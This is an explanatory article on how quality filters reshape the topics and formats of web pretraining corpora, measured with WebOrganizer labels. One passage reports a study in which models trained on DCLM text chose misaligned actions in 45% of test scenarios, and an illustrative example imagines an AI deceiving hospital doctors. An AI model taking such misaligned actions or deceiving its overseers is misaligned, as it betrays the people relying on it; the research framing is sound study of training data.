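# Auditing filtered web corpora with topic and format taxonomies

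## The three corpora and what an audit of them asks

A large language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. Most of that text comes from the public web. Developers extract the readable text from each page, discard junk by rule, remove duplicates and, in many recent recipes, apply a quality filter, which uses a trained classifier to score every page and discards those below a cutoff. Developers mostly judge these filters by how well the resulting models do on tests of knowledge and reasoning. But a filter that discards nine tenths of its input also changes how much fiction, forum argument, scholarship and writing about artificial intelligence is in the training data, and an audit measures that change.

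Three public corpora are well suited to auditing because their makers released the text and the code. FineWeb, from the AI company Hugging Face, is English web text that has been cleaned with rules and deduplicated, but not filtered for quality by a model. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier scores 3 or more out of 5 for educational value. DCLM-baseline, from the research collaboration DataComp for Language Models, contains the pages that a different classifier scores as closest in wording to instructions and explanations. All three start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that has been running since 2007 and is published in snapshots, each a new crawl of part of the web.

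### From a crawl to clean text

Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe how they turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into FineWeb, testing their choices by training small models on competing versions of the text. Common Crawl supplies a plain-text version of each page, but it kept too much menu text, so they extracted the text from the raw HTML with an open-source tool, trafilatura, and the small models improved. A blocklist of addresses then removed adult sites, a language classifier removed pages that scored below 0.65 for English, and rules from an earlier corpus, MassiveText, removed pages with an abnormal length or heavy repetition. About 36 trillion tokens remained after these steps.

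Deduplication cut these to 20 trillion. The method, MinHash, breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. Two pages with similarity *s* match with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% when *s* is 0.7 and 98.8% when *s* is 0.85.

Penedo and colleagues first tried removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots. Only 4 trillion tokens survived, and models trained on them did little better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that survived contained more adverts and incoherent keyword lists than the 90% that was removed. So they deduplicated each snapshot separately instead. As a result, a page that stayed online for ten years can appear in FineWeb dozens of times,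 and an audit that counts FineWeb's contents will count every copy.

A last round of filtering rules cut FineWeb to 15 trillion tokens. Some of the rules came from C4, an older corpus, and three were new. The new rules drop a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if 10% or more of its characters are in repeated lines, or if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters. These rules don't use subject or genre as criteria, but they affect some genres more than others. For example, the line-length rule can remove chat logs and poems with short lines. FineWeb is unfiltered only in the sense that no trained model has scored its pages for quality.

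On the dataset card for *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's developers explain that they deliberately avoided classifiers that define quality as similarity to a "gold" source such as Wikipedia, because such classifiers are known to remove a disproportionate amount of text in particular dialects. According to the card, FineWeb has since grown to more than 18.5 trillion tokens, with crawls up to June 2025, so two audits of "FineWeb" may have sampled different versions.

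### How FineWeb-Edu selects for teaching value

To build the filter for FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, rate the educational value of 460,000 random pages from one FineWeb snapshot on a scale from 0 to 5. Under the prompt's additive scale, a page earns one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among adverts, and another if it addresses elements of education in a superficial or disorganised way. It earns a third if it is coherent, suits educational use and "introduces key concepts relevant to school curricula". The fourth and fifth points require something like a textbook chapter, at a level no higher than grade school.

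The developers chose the school-level wording to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers. But most of the points a page can lose for difficulty are above the cutoff. The third point explicitly allows for concepts too complex for grade-school pupils, so an essay on AI safety won't necessarily fail because it is hard. Short stories are at a disadvantage for a different reason, because no point on the scale is given for narrative itself.

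Running Llama, a 70-billion-parameter model, over all of FineWeb would have taken a great deal of compute, so the developers trained a smaller model to predict its ratings. An embedding model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, turns each page into a vector, and a linear regression on that vector predicts the rating. They fitted the regression to 410,000 of the rated pages, left the embedding model unchanged, and held back the other 50,000 pages for validation. They then rounded the predictions to whole numbers and kept every page that scored 3 or more, so the effective cutoff was a raw prediction of about 2.5.

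The classifier reached an F1 score of 82% on the validation pages. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of kept pages that Llama rated 3 or more) and recall (the fraction of pages Llama rated 3 or more that the classifier keeps). If precision and recall were equal, Llama would have rated nearly one in five kept pages below 3. Llama's ratings were the only standard, so the score does not measure agreement with a human teacher.

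The classifier took 6,000 hours of GPU time to score FineWeb, and a cutoff of 3 reduced the corpus from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion, a little under 9%. Hugging Face also released a version with a cutoff of 2, which *GneissWeb* (Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) puts at 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36% of FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues chose 3 because it gave the best balance of benchmark scores in small models. In a larger test, a model of 1.71 billion parameters trained on the filtered text scored 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, compared with 33% for the same model trained on unfiltered FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

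The same developers also measured how well models trained on each corpus predict text from particular sources, using perplexity, where lower is better. On a sample of Reddit posts, the FineWeb model scored 23.8 and the FineWeb-Edu model 29.9. On scientific papers, the FineWeb-Edu model did better, scoring 23.4 against 32.3 for the FineWeb model. These results are what one would expect if the filter had removed conversation and favoured scholarship, but they are indirect evidence and do not show how much of each kind of text the corpora contain.

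### How DCLM-baseline selects for explanatory wording

DataComp for Language Models (DCLM) is a testbed in which researchers try to build the best training set from the same 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text, using standard training recipes and 53 evaluations. The organisers built their own training set, DCLM-baseline, by cleaning the text with the rules of an earlier corpus, RefinedWeb, removing duplicates and then applying a quality filter. Its text extractor, deduplication method and crawl dates differ from FineWeb's, which complicates direct comparison of the two.

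The quality filter is a fastText classifier, much simpler than the one used for FineWeb-Edu. It assigns a vector to each word and each pair of adjacent words, averages the vectors over the page, and passes the average to a linear classifier that returns a number between 0 and 1. Word order beyond those pairs doesn't affect the score, so the plot of a story or the soundness of an argument can affect it only through the words and word pairs on the page.

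The organisers trained this classifier to separate two sets of about 200,000 documents each. The positive examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, mostly written by language models, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The negative examples were random pages from the cleaned crawl. The organisers then scored the whole cleaned crawl and kept the top-scoring tenth, roughly 4 trillion tokens.

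DCLM-baseline's score measures how much a page's wording looks like an answer to somebody's question and how little it looks like the average of the web. Nobody rated pages for quality, and some of the random pages used as negative examples were surely well written. The filter is similar to those Hugging Face avoided when building FineWeb, with forum answers and model-written text in place of Wikipedia. Its cutoff is a fraction, so it would keep a tenth of the pages however good or bad the crawl was, whereas FineWeb-Edu's is a fixed point on a rating scale, so a crawl richer in teaching material would yield a larger corpus.

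Emami Gohari and colleagues note that each of these filtered corpora relies on a single classifier that removes around 90% of the data, and *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure. Both teams object that this leaves too little text for the longest training runs. For an audit, the reliance on one classifier matters more, because nothing else in the recipe offsets whatever that classifier favours. The effects also extend beyond these two corpora. Emami Gohari and colleagues reuse the DCLM classifier as one of several filters in their own corpus of about 10 trillion tokens, and Hugging Face's *FinePDFs-Edu* adapts the FineWeb-Edu recipe to PDF documents in 69 languages, with ratings from a newer model.

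### The question and its measures

Some of the text that a filter keeps or drops is alignment-relevant content, meaning text that may shape how a model expects an AI to behave. This includes fiction with AI characters, AI safety writing and news about the conduct of AI systems, but not a manual for installing a machine-learning library, even though its subject is AI. The share of alignment-relevant content might matter because a model may draw on what it learned about AIs in training when prompted to act as an AI assistant. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) found evidence of this. Models trained on DCLM text chose the misaligned action in 45% of test scenarios, compared with 31% for models trained on data with most of the writing about AI filtered out.

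An auditor compares a filtered corpus with its pool (the pages given to the filter) to estimate how the share of each kind of text changed, and how sure they can be of that estimate. The pool for FineWeb-Edu is FineWeb. DCLM-baseline has a different pool, the DCLM organisers' own cleaned crawl as it stood just before the fastText step.

To illustrate the terms with made-up numbers, suppose a pool holds 1,000 pages and 1,000,000 tokens. Fifty of the pages are fiction, and they hold 100,000 tokens in total. A filter keeps 100 pages with 120,000 tokens in total, including two fiction pages with 6,000 tokens between them.

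| Measure, for fiction | Counting documents | Counting tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pool | 50 / 1,000 = 5% | 100,000 / 1,000,000 = 10% |
| Share of the filtered corpus | 2 / 100 = 2% | 6,000 / 120,000 = 5% |
| Amplification ratio | 2% / 5% = 0.4 | 5% / 10% = 0.5 |
| Pass rate | 2 / 50 = 4% | 6,000 / 100,000 = 6% |

Document share is the fraction of a corpus's pages that belong to a category, and token share is the fraction of its tokens. The two differ when the category's pages are longer or shorter than average, as fiction pages are in the example. Document counts describe a filter's decisions more directly because it keeps or removes whole pages, but token share is a better measure of what a model is trained on. With the proportions in the example, 500 billion training tokens would include 50 billion tokens of fiction if drawn from the pool, but only 25 billion if drawn from the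 filtered corpus.

The amplification ratio is a category's share after filtering divided by its share before, so a ratio above 1 means the filter increased the category's share. The pass rate is the fraction of a category's pages or tokens that the filter keeps. If a category has *n* of the pool's *N* pages, and the filter keeps a fraction *p* of the category and a fraction *P* of the whole pool, then the category's share goes from *n*/*N* to *np*/*NP*, and the amplification ratio is *p*/*P*. In the example, that is 4% divided by 10%, or 0.4.

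A category's pass rate is therefore hard to interpret without the overall pass rate. When a filter drops 96% of fiction but also 90% of all pages, fiction's share of the pages falls by 60%, much less than the 96% alone would suggest. The formula also limits how much a share can grow. No category can pass at more than 100%, so a filter that keeps a tenth of its pool can multiply a category's share by at most ten, though it can reduce a share to zero.

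The ratio of 0.4 is uncertain because it rests on only two surviving pages. If a third had survived in place of some other page, the ratio would have been 0.6. Real audits use far larger samples, but even those contain few surviving pages of a rare kind of text. The label "fiction" also usually comes from a classifier, which makes mistakes.

In a rough audit of FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues sampled 50,000 pages from it and 50,000 from FineWeb, used an algorithm to find the 100 densest clusters of similar pages, and had a Llama model name each cluster. Clusters on education and history were larger in FineWeb-Edu than in FineWeb, and clusters on business and entertainment were smaller. But clusters found this way depend on the pages in the sample. Another pair of corpora would yield different clusters, and an "entertainment" cluster in one analysis might not cover the same kinds of pages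 as in another. Comparing several filters therefore requires categories that stay the same across corpora.

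## How WebOrganizer assigns a topic and a format to each page

WebOrganizer is a tool that labels every web page with one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. The topic is what the page is about, and the format is what kind of page it is, judged by style, purpose and venue. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) describe how they drew up the two lists and trained a small classifier for each. They say their own paper would have the topic Science & Technology and the format Academic Writing.

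### Drafting the categories

Wettig and colleagues wanted a list of categories short enough to take in at a glance, with each category recognisable to people and covering a reasonable share of the web. Sorting pages by website would have needed no classifier, but there are far too many sites. The 200-billion-token sample of cleaned Common Crawl text they studied includes about 18,500 sites with more than 1,000 pages each, and another 14.7 million with fewer.

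The WebOrganizer team started from existing lists, including the volunteer-edited web directory curlie.org, Google's advertising categories and Wikipedia's subject hierarchy, and also looked at the sites with the most pages in the crawl. They drafted definitions from the common themes, then had a large Llama model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, classify sample pages. They read the results and revised the definitions, repeating the process until they were satisfied. They also merged smaller subjects into larger ones. For example, mathematics went into Science & Technology, and mining, agriculture and manufacturing became a single topic called Industrial.

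Some revisions reflect the model's limits. Llama's choice between comment section and discussion forum was often uncertain, so Wettig and colleagues merged the two into one format, Comment Section. An audit therefore can't use this category alone to measure how much forum argument a filter removes, because it also includes comments on news stories and blog posts.

| List | Categories |
|---|---|
| Topics | Adult; Art & Design; Crime & Law; Education & Jobs; Entertainment; Fashion & Beauty; Finance & Business; Food & Dining; Games; Hardware; Health; History; Home & Hobbies; Industrial; Literature; Politics; Religion; Science & Technology; Social Life; Software; Software Development; Sports & Fitness; Transportation; Travel |
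| Formats | About (Org.); About (Personal); Academic Writing; Audio Transcript; Comment Section; Content Listing; Creative Writing; Customer Support; Documentation; FAQ; Knowledge Article; Legal Notices; Listicle; News (Org.); News Article; Nonfiction Writing; Personal Blog; Product Page; Q&A Forum; Spam / Ads; Structured Data; Truncated; Tutorial; User Review |

### Rules for pages that fit several categories

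WebOrganizer assigns each page exactly one topic and one format, so its definitions include rules for pages that fit more than one category. Several of these rules put pages in categories that a reader wouldn't guess from the category names.

| Page | Label under the rules | Label one might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Book excerpt about a first date | Social Life (topic) | Literature |
| Essay on moral philosophy | Literature (topic) | None of the 24 |
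| Lesson in mathematics | Science & Technology (topic) | Education & Jobs |
| Detailed description of a tourist destination | History (topic) | Travel |
| Interview in a newspaper | Audio Transcript (format) | News Article |
| Newspaper editorial or long profile | Nonfiction Writing (format) | News Article |
| Blog post by a company or university | News (Org.) (format) | Personal Blog |
| Thread on Reddit | Comment Section (format) | Q&A Forum |

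WebOrganizer assigns a story the topic of its contents, whatever its style, so the Literature topic mostly holds writing about books, along with linguistics, philosophy and related subjects. Fiction is in the Creative Writing format, together with poems and song lyrics. An auditor who used the Literature topic to measure fiction would count book criticism and philosophy and miss most of the stories.

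The format rules also split up writing on the same subject. Suppose four authors make the same argument about the risks of AI. WebOrganizer would label a researcher's paper Academic Writing, a magazine essayist's version Nonfiction Writing, an AI company's version News (Org.), and an amateur's version Personal Blog. A filter that favours papers over blogs would therefore change who makes the argument in the training data, even if the total amount of text about AI risk stayed the same.

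Some boundaries between formats are unclear. The definition of Comment Section gives Reddit as an example, while Q&A Forum covers sites with an explicit question-and-answer format, such as Quora. Posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, some of which helped to train DCLM's quality filter, seem to fit both. Knowledge Article requires a neutral style and either a moderated platform, such as Wikipedia, or a reputable publisher. A classifier given only the text and URL has to infer the publisher's reputation.

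Suppose a page on someone's personal blog contains a chapter of their novel, with a few readers' comments underneath. In the chapter, an AI system that runs a hospital starts to deceive the doctors. The topic can't be Literature, because the text is literary only in style. Health and Science & Technology are both plausible, and the definitions don't settle which is right because no topic is specific to AI. The format could be Creative Writing, Personal Blog or Comment Section. Wettig and colleagues tell the model to choose the most prominent one, which here is Creative Writing.

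### From a prompt to a small classifier

Wettig and colleagues label each page by prompting Llama separately for topic and format. Each prompt includes the page's address, up to 50,000 characters of its text, and 24 category definitions lettered A to X. Llama must answer with one letter and then explain its choice. In both prompts, the researchers warn against shortcuts, such as matching words on the page to words in the definitions. In the format prompt, they add that "/blog/" in an address doesn't prove that the page is a personal blog, since the addresses of organisations' announcements often contain it too.

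Language models tend to favour answers in certain positions in a list, so the order of the definitions is random for every page. The prompt also contains five worked examples before the page, again in random order. Each pairs a page that could fit more than one category with an explanation of how to choose between them.

The letters serve a second purpose. Before a language model produces a word, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and each letter is a single token. Wettig and colleagues read off the probabilities of the 24 letters and rescale them to add up to 1:

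*p*(category) = P(its letter) / (P(A) + P(B) + … + P(X))

The result is a soft label, which records the probability the model assigns to each category. For the hospital chapter, the topic label might be 50% Science & Technology, 35% Health and 15% Literature, and the format label 80% Creative Writing, 15% Personal Blog and 5% Comment Section. (These numbers are illustrative.) The model writes the letter before the explanation, so the explanation can't affect the soft label.

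To save compute, Wettig and colleagues trained small models to imitate the large one, a technique called distillation that FineWeb-Edu's developers also used. They started from gte-base-en-v1.5, an embedding model with 140 million parameters, and trained one copy to label topics and another to label formats. This training updated the embedding model's own weights, which FineWeb-Edu's developers had left frozen in theirs.

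The small models learned in two stages, first from a million pages labelled by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is much cheaper to run, and then from 80,000 pages labelled by the 405-billion-parameter model. All the pages came from Common Crawl text that the DCLM organisers had cleaned by rule and deduplicated. Both stages used the soft labels as training targets, so on the hospital chapter a small model would learn to put Science & Technology first and also give Health a substantial probability.

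The small classifiers can process up to 8,192 tokens of a page, while Llama processed up to 50,000 characters, which is roughly 12,000 tokens of ordinary English. On a very long page, such as several chapters of a novel, the classifiers therefore use less of the text than Llama did.

Each classifier takes a page's URL and text and returns a probability for each of 24 categories. In the model card for WebOrganizer's *FormatClassifier*, the example page contains only the question "How to make a good sandwich?" and a link to the article. The classifier labels it Truncated, which is consistent with the definition of Tutorial, since a Tutorial page must contain the instructions. The example for WebOrganizer's *TopicClassifier* is the opening of a guide to building a computer, which the classifier labels Hardware, although do-it-yourself projects normally belong to Home & Hobbies.

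When Wettig and colleagues labelled their 200-billion-token corpus, they kept only the most probable category for each page. In their statistics, the hospital chapter would count entirely as Science & Technology, and its 35% probability of Health would not be counted. They suggest that future versions could allow several labels per page. They have released the labelled corpus and caution on its website that some labels may be wrong.

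To sort a much larger corpus, *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on an open language model, distilled the topic classifier again, into a simpler fastText model like the one DCLM uses for quality. It divided 8 trillion tokens of web text into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 bands by quality score. It didn't label formats, so its partition can show how much text about health or politics falls in each quality band, but not how much fiction or forum discussion does.

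### What the accuracy figures measure

Wettig and colleagues tested the classifiers on 10,000 pages not used in training. They included only pages where the large Llama model gave its chosen category a probability of at least 75%, which was true of 86% of pages for topics and 79% for formats. They then measured how often the small classifier's category matched the large model's. They also tested versions trained in a single stage and versions that were not given the page's URL.

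| Classifier | Topics, average | Topics, worst category | Formats, average | Formats, worst category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.5% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 80.5% |
| Without two-stage training | 91.8% | 84.3% | 90.2% | 74.1% |
| Without the page's address | 92.1% | 86.0% | 88.9% | 80.2% |

Two-stage training barely changed average accuracy but raised accuracy on the worst format by more than six percentage points. Including the URL helped more with formats than with topics, as one might expect, since a page's format depends partly on where it is published. An auditor whose corpus lacks URLs can use text-only versions of both classifiers, which are somewhat less accurate.

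For an audit of alignment-relevant content, the worst-category figures matter more than the averages because such content may be concentrated in small categories. Average accuracy across formats can be 91.8% even if the classifier does poorly on a format with few pages. Its accuracy on the worst format is 80.5%, but Wettig and colleagues don't identify that format. It could be Creative Writing or one of less interest, such as Legal Notices. They also don't publish a table showing which categories the classifier confuses. Personal Blog has about twelve times as many tokens as Creative Writing in their corpus, so if the classifier mislabelled just 2% of blog text as creative, Creative Writing would grow by nearly a quarter. Correcting a measured shift for such errors requires error rates for each category.

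The 75% threshold removes the pages that are hardest to label. With the invented probabilities above, the hospital chapter would be in the format test, because Llama's top format has a probability of 80%, but not in the topic test, because its top topic has only 50%. An audit has to count the removed pages too. For topics, the small classifier agrees with Llama on 93.5% of the 86% of pages that pass the threshold, or about 80% of all pages. Depending on how often the two models agree on the other 14%, overall agreement is somewhere between 80% and 94%. For formats, the range is 73% to 94%. If the two models agreed on 60% of the removed pages, which is only a guess, overall agreement would be 89% for topics and 85% for formats.

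Llama's own labels are not entirely stable either. When Wettig and colleagues repeated the labelling with the definitions and examples in a different random order, Llama assigned the same topic 98% of the time and the same format 97% of the time, again counting only the confident pages. They conclude that the small classifiers add 4.4 to 5.1 percentage points of error to this instability. But if Llama consistently misapplied a definition, its labels would still agree between runs, and the small classifier would learn the mistake.

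Comparing the labels with people's judgements on a fresh sample would help expose such mistakes. Wettig and colleagues reviewed Llama's labels while drafting the definitions, but they do not report such a comparison. They also say that the web can be divided in many valid ways and that theirs is not a definitive "ground truth".

Some evidence comes from a corpus built by the company Essential AI. Hojel, Pust and colleagues (2025), in *Essential-Web v1.0*, reused WebOrganizer's format definitions, adding an option for pages that resist classification, and checked how far different language models agreed on them. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa,

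κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

where *P*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *P*ₑ the rate expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance would produce, and 1 when they always agree. On 2,017 random pages, with no confidence threshold, three open models had kappas of 0.80 to 0.89 for format when compared with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That suggests the definitions are clear enough for unrelated models to apply them in much the same way. The test was more lenient than WebOrganizer's, however. Each model could give a page two formats, and the researchers counted a match if any of them overlapped. It also didn't include WebOrganizer's own classifiers.

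Hojel and colleagues then asked six people to label 1,150 documents, with three people labelling each half. Kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between pairs of people, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between people and two strong language models. All six people agreed more with the models than with the other people. The two models agreed with each other most, with a kappa of 0.81. One explanation is that the models' labels are close to a consensus from which individual people differ in different ways. Another is that the models share labelling tendencies that people don't have, in which case agreement between the models would be weak evidence that their labels are correct.

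These figures are averages over four labelling tasks: format, subject, depth of reasoning and educational level. People may well have disagreed more about reasoning and level than about format, because those two are matters of degree. So the study doesn't establish how well people agree on WebOrganizer's formats, and it is even weaker evidence of how often they would agree with its classifiers.

The reported accuracy may not hold for quality-filtered text, because the test pages came from text that had not yet passed through a quality filter, and the pages that a filter keeps are not typical of their categories. DCLM's filter favors explanatory wording, so the personal blogs it keeps probably read more like tutorials or knowledge articles than the average blog does. If the format classifier mislabels more blogs as a result, some of the apparent growth in tutorials after filtering would be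 mislabeled blogs. Accuracy could also be higher on filtered text, because a filter removes many fragments and junk pages that may be hard to label. Wettig and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for filtered text.

### Why format needs its own labels

Two lists of categories are only useful if the second adds something to the first. If every page about relationships were a story and every page about software were a manual, knowing the topic would be enough to know the format. Wettig and colleagues tested for this overlap with normalised mutual information (NMI). For a topic *T* and a format *F*,

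NMI(*T*; *F*) = 2 *I*(*T*; *F*) / (*H*(*T*) + *H*(*F*))

Here *H*(*T*) is the entropy of the topics, −Σ *p*(*t*) log *p*(*t*), which measures how uncertain one is about a page's topic before seeing the page. *H*(*F*) is the same for formats. The mutual information *I*(*T*; *F*) is the amount by which learning one label reduces the uncertainty about the other:

*I*(*T*; *F*) = Σ *p*(*t*, *f*) log [ *p*(*t*, *f*) / (*p*(*t*) *p*(*f*)) ]

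The NMI is 0 if topic and format are independent, because *p*(*t*, *f*) then equals *p*(*t*) *p*(*f*) for every pair and each logarithm is zero. The NMI is 1 if each label determines the other.

In the 200-billion-token corpus, the NMI between topic and format is about 0.10. For illustration, suppose there were only two topics and two formats, each covering half of the pages. Each topic would be split 50/50 between the formats if the NMI were 0, and about 68/32 if it were 0.10. Knowing a page's topic would then help in guessing its format, but the guess would still be wrong about a third of the time.

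Particular categories can be strongly linked even when the average is this low. Wettig and colleagues found that most topics and formats occur together about as often as chance would predict, with exceptions such as the topic Software Development and the format Documentation. If a filter increased the share of both, an auditor should hesitate to count that as two separate findings.

The same measure shows why Wettig and colleagues didn't let an algorithm find the categories. The usual method, k-means clustering, represents each page as a vector and sorts the vectors into a chosen number of groups, *k*. It places *k* centres among the vectors, assigns each page to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its pages, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. They ran it with 24 clusters, using the embedding model they started from when training their classifiers.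 The clusters were more even in size than the topics or formats, but had no names or descriptions.

| Comparison | NMI | Equivalent split with two even categories |
|---|---|---|
| Topic and format | 0.10 | 68 / 32 |
| Clusters and format | 0.13 | 71 / 29 |
| Clusters and topic | 0.46 | 88 / 12 |

The clusters therefore follow topic far more closely than format. The format labels are slightly less accurate than the topic labels, which would lower their NMI a little, but hardly enough to explain a gap this large. The text does contain information about format, since the same embedding model can be trained to recognise it from labelled examples. Without that training, two pages about diabetes tend to have similar vectors even if one is a research paper and the other a forum thread.

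The clusters in Penedo and colleagues' audit of FineWeb-Edu are also named after subjects. Using more clusters doesn't solve the problem. When Wettig and colleagues increased the number from 24 to 576, the NMI values changed by no more than 0.03. If a corpus's fiction is spread thinly over many subjects, a filter could remove most of it while hardly changing the relative sizes of the clusters.

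## How each filter changes the mix of topics and formats

Wettig and colleagues compared two quality filters, the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers, on the 200-billion-token corpus they had labelled. They scored every page with both classifiers and, for each one, kept the highest-scoring pages until they had 30 billion tokens. They then calculated the share of each topic and format in the full corpus and in the two selections. Because both classifiers selected the same amount of text from the same pages, any difference between the selections comes from the classifiers.

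The pool comes from a slice of Common Crawl that the DCLM organisers provide for small experiments. Wettig and colleagues cut this slice from 1.64 trillion tokens to 200 billion with RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication. They left out the RefinedWeb rule that excludes sites such as Wikipedia, so both filters could choose from those sites. Each filter selected 30 billion tokens, or 15% of the pool, while the filtering behind the published corpora kept 9% and 10%. The two selections therefore differ from the released FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-baseline, although they come from the same classifiers.

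### The shares before and after filtering

The table lists the categories likeliest to hold alignment-relevant content. The figures are percentages of tokens, with the amplification ratio in brackets.

| Category | Pool | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Formats** | | | |
| Creative Writing | 1.9 | 1.3 (0.7) | 5.4 (2.9) |
| Comment Section | 8.3 | 4.4 (0.5) | 12.4 (1.5) |
| Q&A Forum | 0.8 | 1.2 (1.5) | 2.6 (3.2) |
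| Personal Blog | 22.9 | 16.2 (0.7) | 26.0 (1.1) |
| Nonfiction Writing | 6.6 | 13.7 (2.1) | 11.0 (1.7) |
| Academic Writing | 2.7 | 9.7 (3.6) | 4.9 (1.8) |
| Knowledge Article | 3.6 | 15.2 (4.2) | 6.9 (1.9) |
| Audio Transcript | 2.5 | 1.7 (0.7) | 5.1 (2.0) |
| News Article | 9.0 | 6.7 (0.7) | 3.9 (0.4) |
| News (Org.) | 3.4 | 2.6 (0.8) | 0.6 (0.2) |
| **Topics** | | | |
| Science & Technology | 4.1 | 15.8 (3.8) | 8.4 (2.0) |
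| Literature | 4.9 | 5.9 (1.2) | 7.7 (1.6) |
| Entertainment | 8.1 | 1.6 (0.2) | 8.8 (1.1) |

The two halves of the table overlap. A forum thread about a film with a murderous computer counts once under Comment Section and once under Entertainment.

The effect of quality filtering on stories and forum arguments depends on the filter. FineWeb-Edu reduces the share of Creative Writing by about a third, while DCLM nearly triples it, so DCLM's selection has four times as much Creative Writing. FineWeb-Edu also reduces the share of Comment Section text, and DCLM increases it. Both filters increase the shares of Academic Writing and Knowledge Article text, but FineWeb-Edu's selection has about twice as much of these two formats as DCLM's.

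Both filters reduce the share of news, and DCLM reduces it more. The steepest drop in the table is in News (Org.), the format for press releases and company blogs, which DCLM cuts to about a fifth of its former share. If writing about AI shifts in the same way as the categories it belongs to, a model trained on DCLM's selection would be exposed to proportionally more stories and arguments about AI, and far fewer announcements by AI companies, than one trained on the pool.

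The same figures give pass rates. The pool holds about 3.8 billion tokens of Creative Writing (1.9% of 200 billion), and DCLM's selection holds about 1.6 billion (5.4% of 30 billion), so roughly 43% of the stories, poems and lyrics passed. Multiplying the format's ratio of 2.9 by the overall pass rate of 15% gives the same result. FineWeb-Edu's selection holds about 0.4 billion tokens of Creative Writing, a pass rate of about 10%. Its ratio for Knowledge Article is 4.2, so 63% of that format passed (4.2 × 15%).

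Adding up the percentage points gained by every category that grew gives a rough measure of how much a filter changes the whole mix. Across the 24 topics, the total is 36 points under FineWeb-Edu and 20 under DCLM. Across the 24 formats, it is 31 and 28. DCLM thus changes formats almost as much as FineWeb-Edu does, but topics much less. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out that DCLM's training examples are alike in form but cover a broad range of topics, which may be one reason for the difference.

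Sampling error hardly matters in these figures, because WebOrganizer labelled the entire pool. Labelling error could matter more. For mislabelled blogs to explain all of the 3.5-point rise in Creative Writing under DCLM, about one in eight tokens of the surviving blog text would have to be wrongly labelled Creative Writing. That seems too many for a classifier that agrees with its teacher on 92% of clear cases. Labelling error could more easily explain FineWeb-Edu's drop of 0.6 points.

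### Why DCLM keeps stories and threads

Neither source of DCLM's positive examples is a fiction collection, so it is odd that Creative Writing gains so much. Part of the answer may lie in what such a classifier computes. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, start from the standard result that an ideal classifier, trained on equal numbers of positive examples and ordinary web pages, gives a page *x* the score

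*s*(*x*) = *p*₊(*x*) / (*p*₊(*x*) + *p*₀(*x*))

where *p*₊ is the probability of such a page among the positive examples and *p*₀ its probability in the ordinary crawl. The score rises with the ratio *p*₊/*p*₀. A page can therefore rank high because it is typical of the positive examples or because it is rare on the web.

Stories can gain from the filter even if they are rare among the positive examples, as long as they are more common there than in the crawl. Suppose they made up 4% of the positive examples and 2% of the crawl. The ratio would be 2 and their typical score 0.67. If product pages made up 1% of the positive examples and 11% of the crawl, their typical score would be 0.08.

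The word weights in the released DCLM classifier fit this account. Because the classifier is linear, each word has a fixed influence on the score, which Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Predictive Data Selection*. Among the words that raise the score most are "Why", "Answer:", "assistant.", "Question:" and "ELI5", the usual abbreviation of the Reddit forum's name. Among those that lower it most are "Comment", "Posted", "Post", "View", "©" and years such as 2012. These mostly come from bylines, dates, buttons and similar page elements, which a chapter of a novel has very little of. "Write" and "Generate" also raise the score, so another possible explanation for the rise in fiction is that the instruction data contains stories written on request. Wettig and colleagues report the rise without explaining it.

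Shum and colleagues also provide a check on the category shares that doesn't depend on WebOrganizer's labels. They ran both classifiers on text from the DCLM organisers' cleaned crawl, kept 10% with each, and listed the websites that contributed the most characters. Wikipedia led FineWeb-Edu's list, followed by Wikisource and reference.com, with the journal publisher MDPI and Britannica close behind. DCLM's list began with Physics Forums, Mathematics Stack Exchange, Reddit and the technology forum Slashdot, and also included Hacker News and TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions. The lists are what one would expect if FineWeb-Edu's classifier favours reference works and scholarship and DCLM's favours questions and discussion.

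The two filters also keep pages of different lengths. In the same experiment, the average page had about 3,500 characters before filtering, 5,100 after FineWeb-Edu and 2,500 after DCLM. DCLM's selection therefore contains roughly twice as many pages as FineWeb-Edu's for the same number of tokens. An audit that counted pages would get different shares from those above.

### Testing how much the category mix explains

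Wettig and colleagues describe a quality filter as an implicit mixture. A single cutoff on a quality score determines both how much text comes from each category and which pages are kept. The result is the same as setting a quota for each category, equal to its share after filtering, and filling that quota with the category's highest-scoring pages. *Olmo 3* sets its topic quotas explicitly, by choosing weights for the topics as well as filtering by quality.

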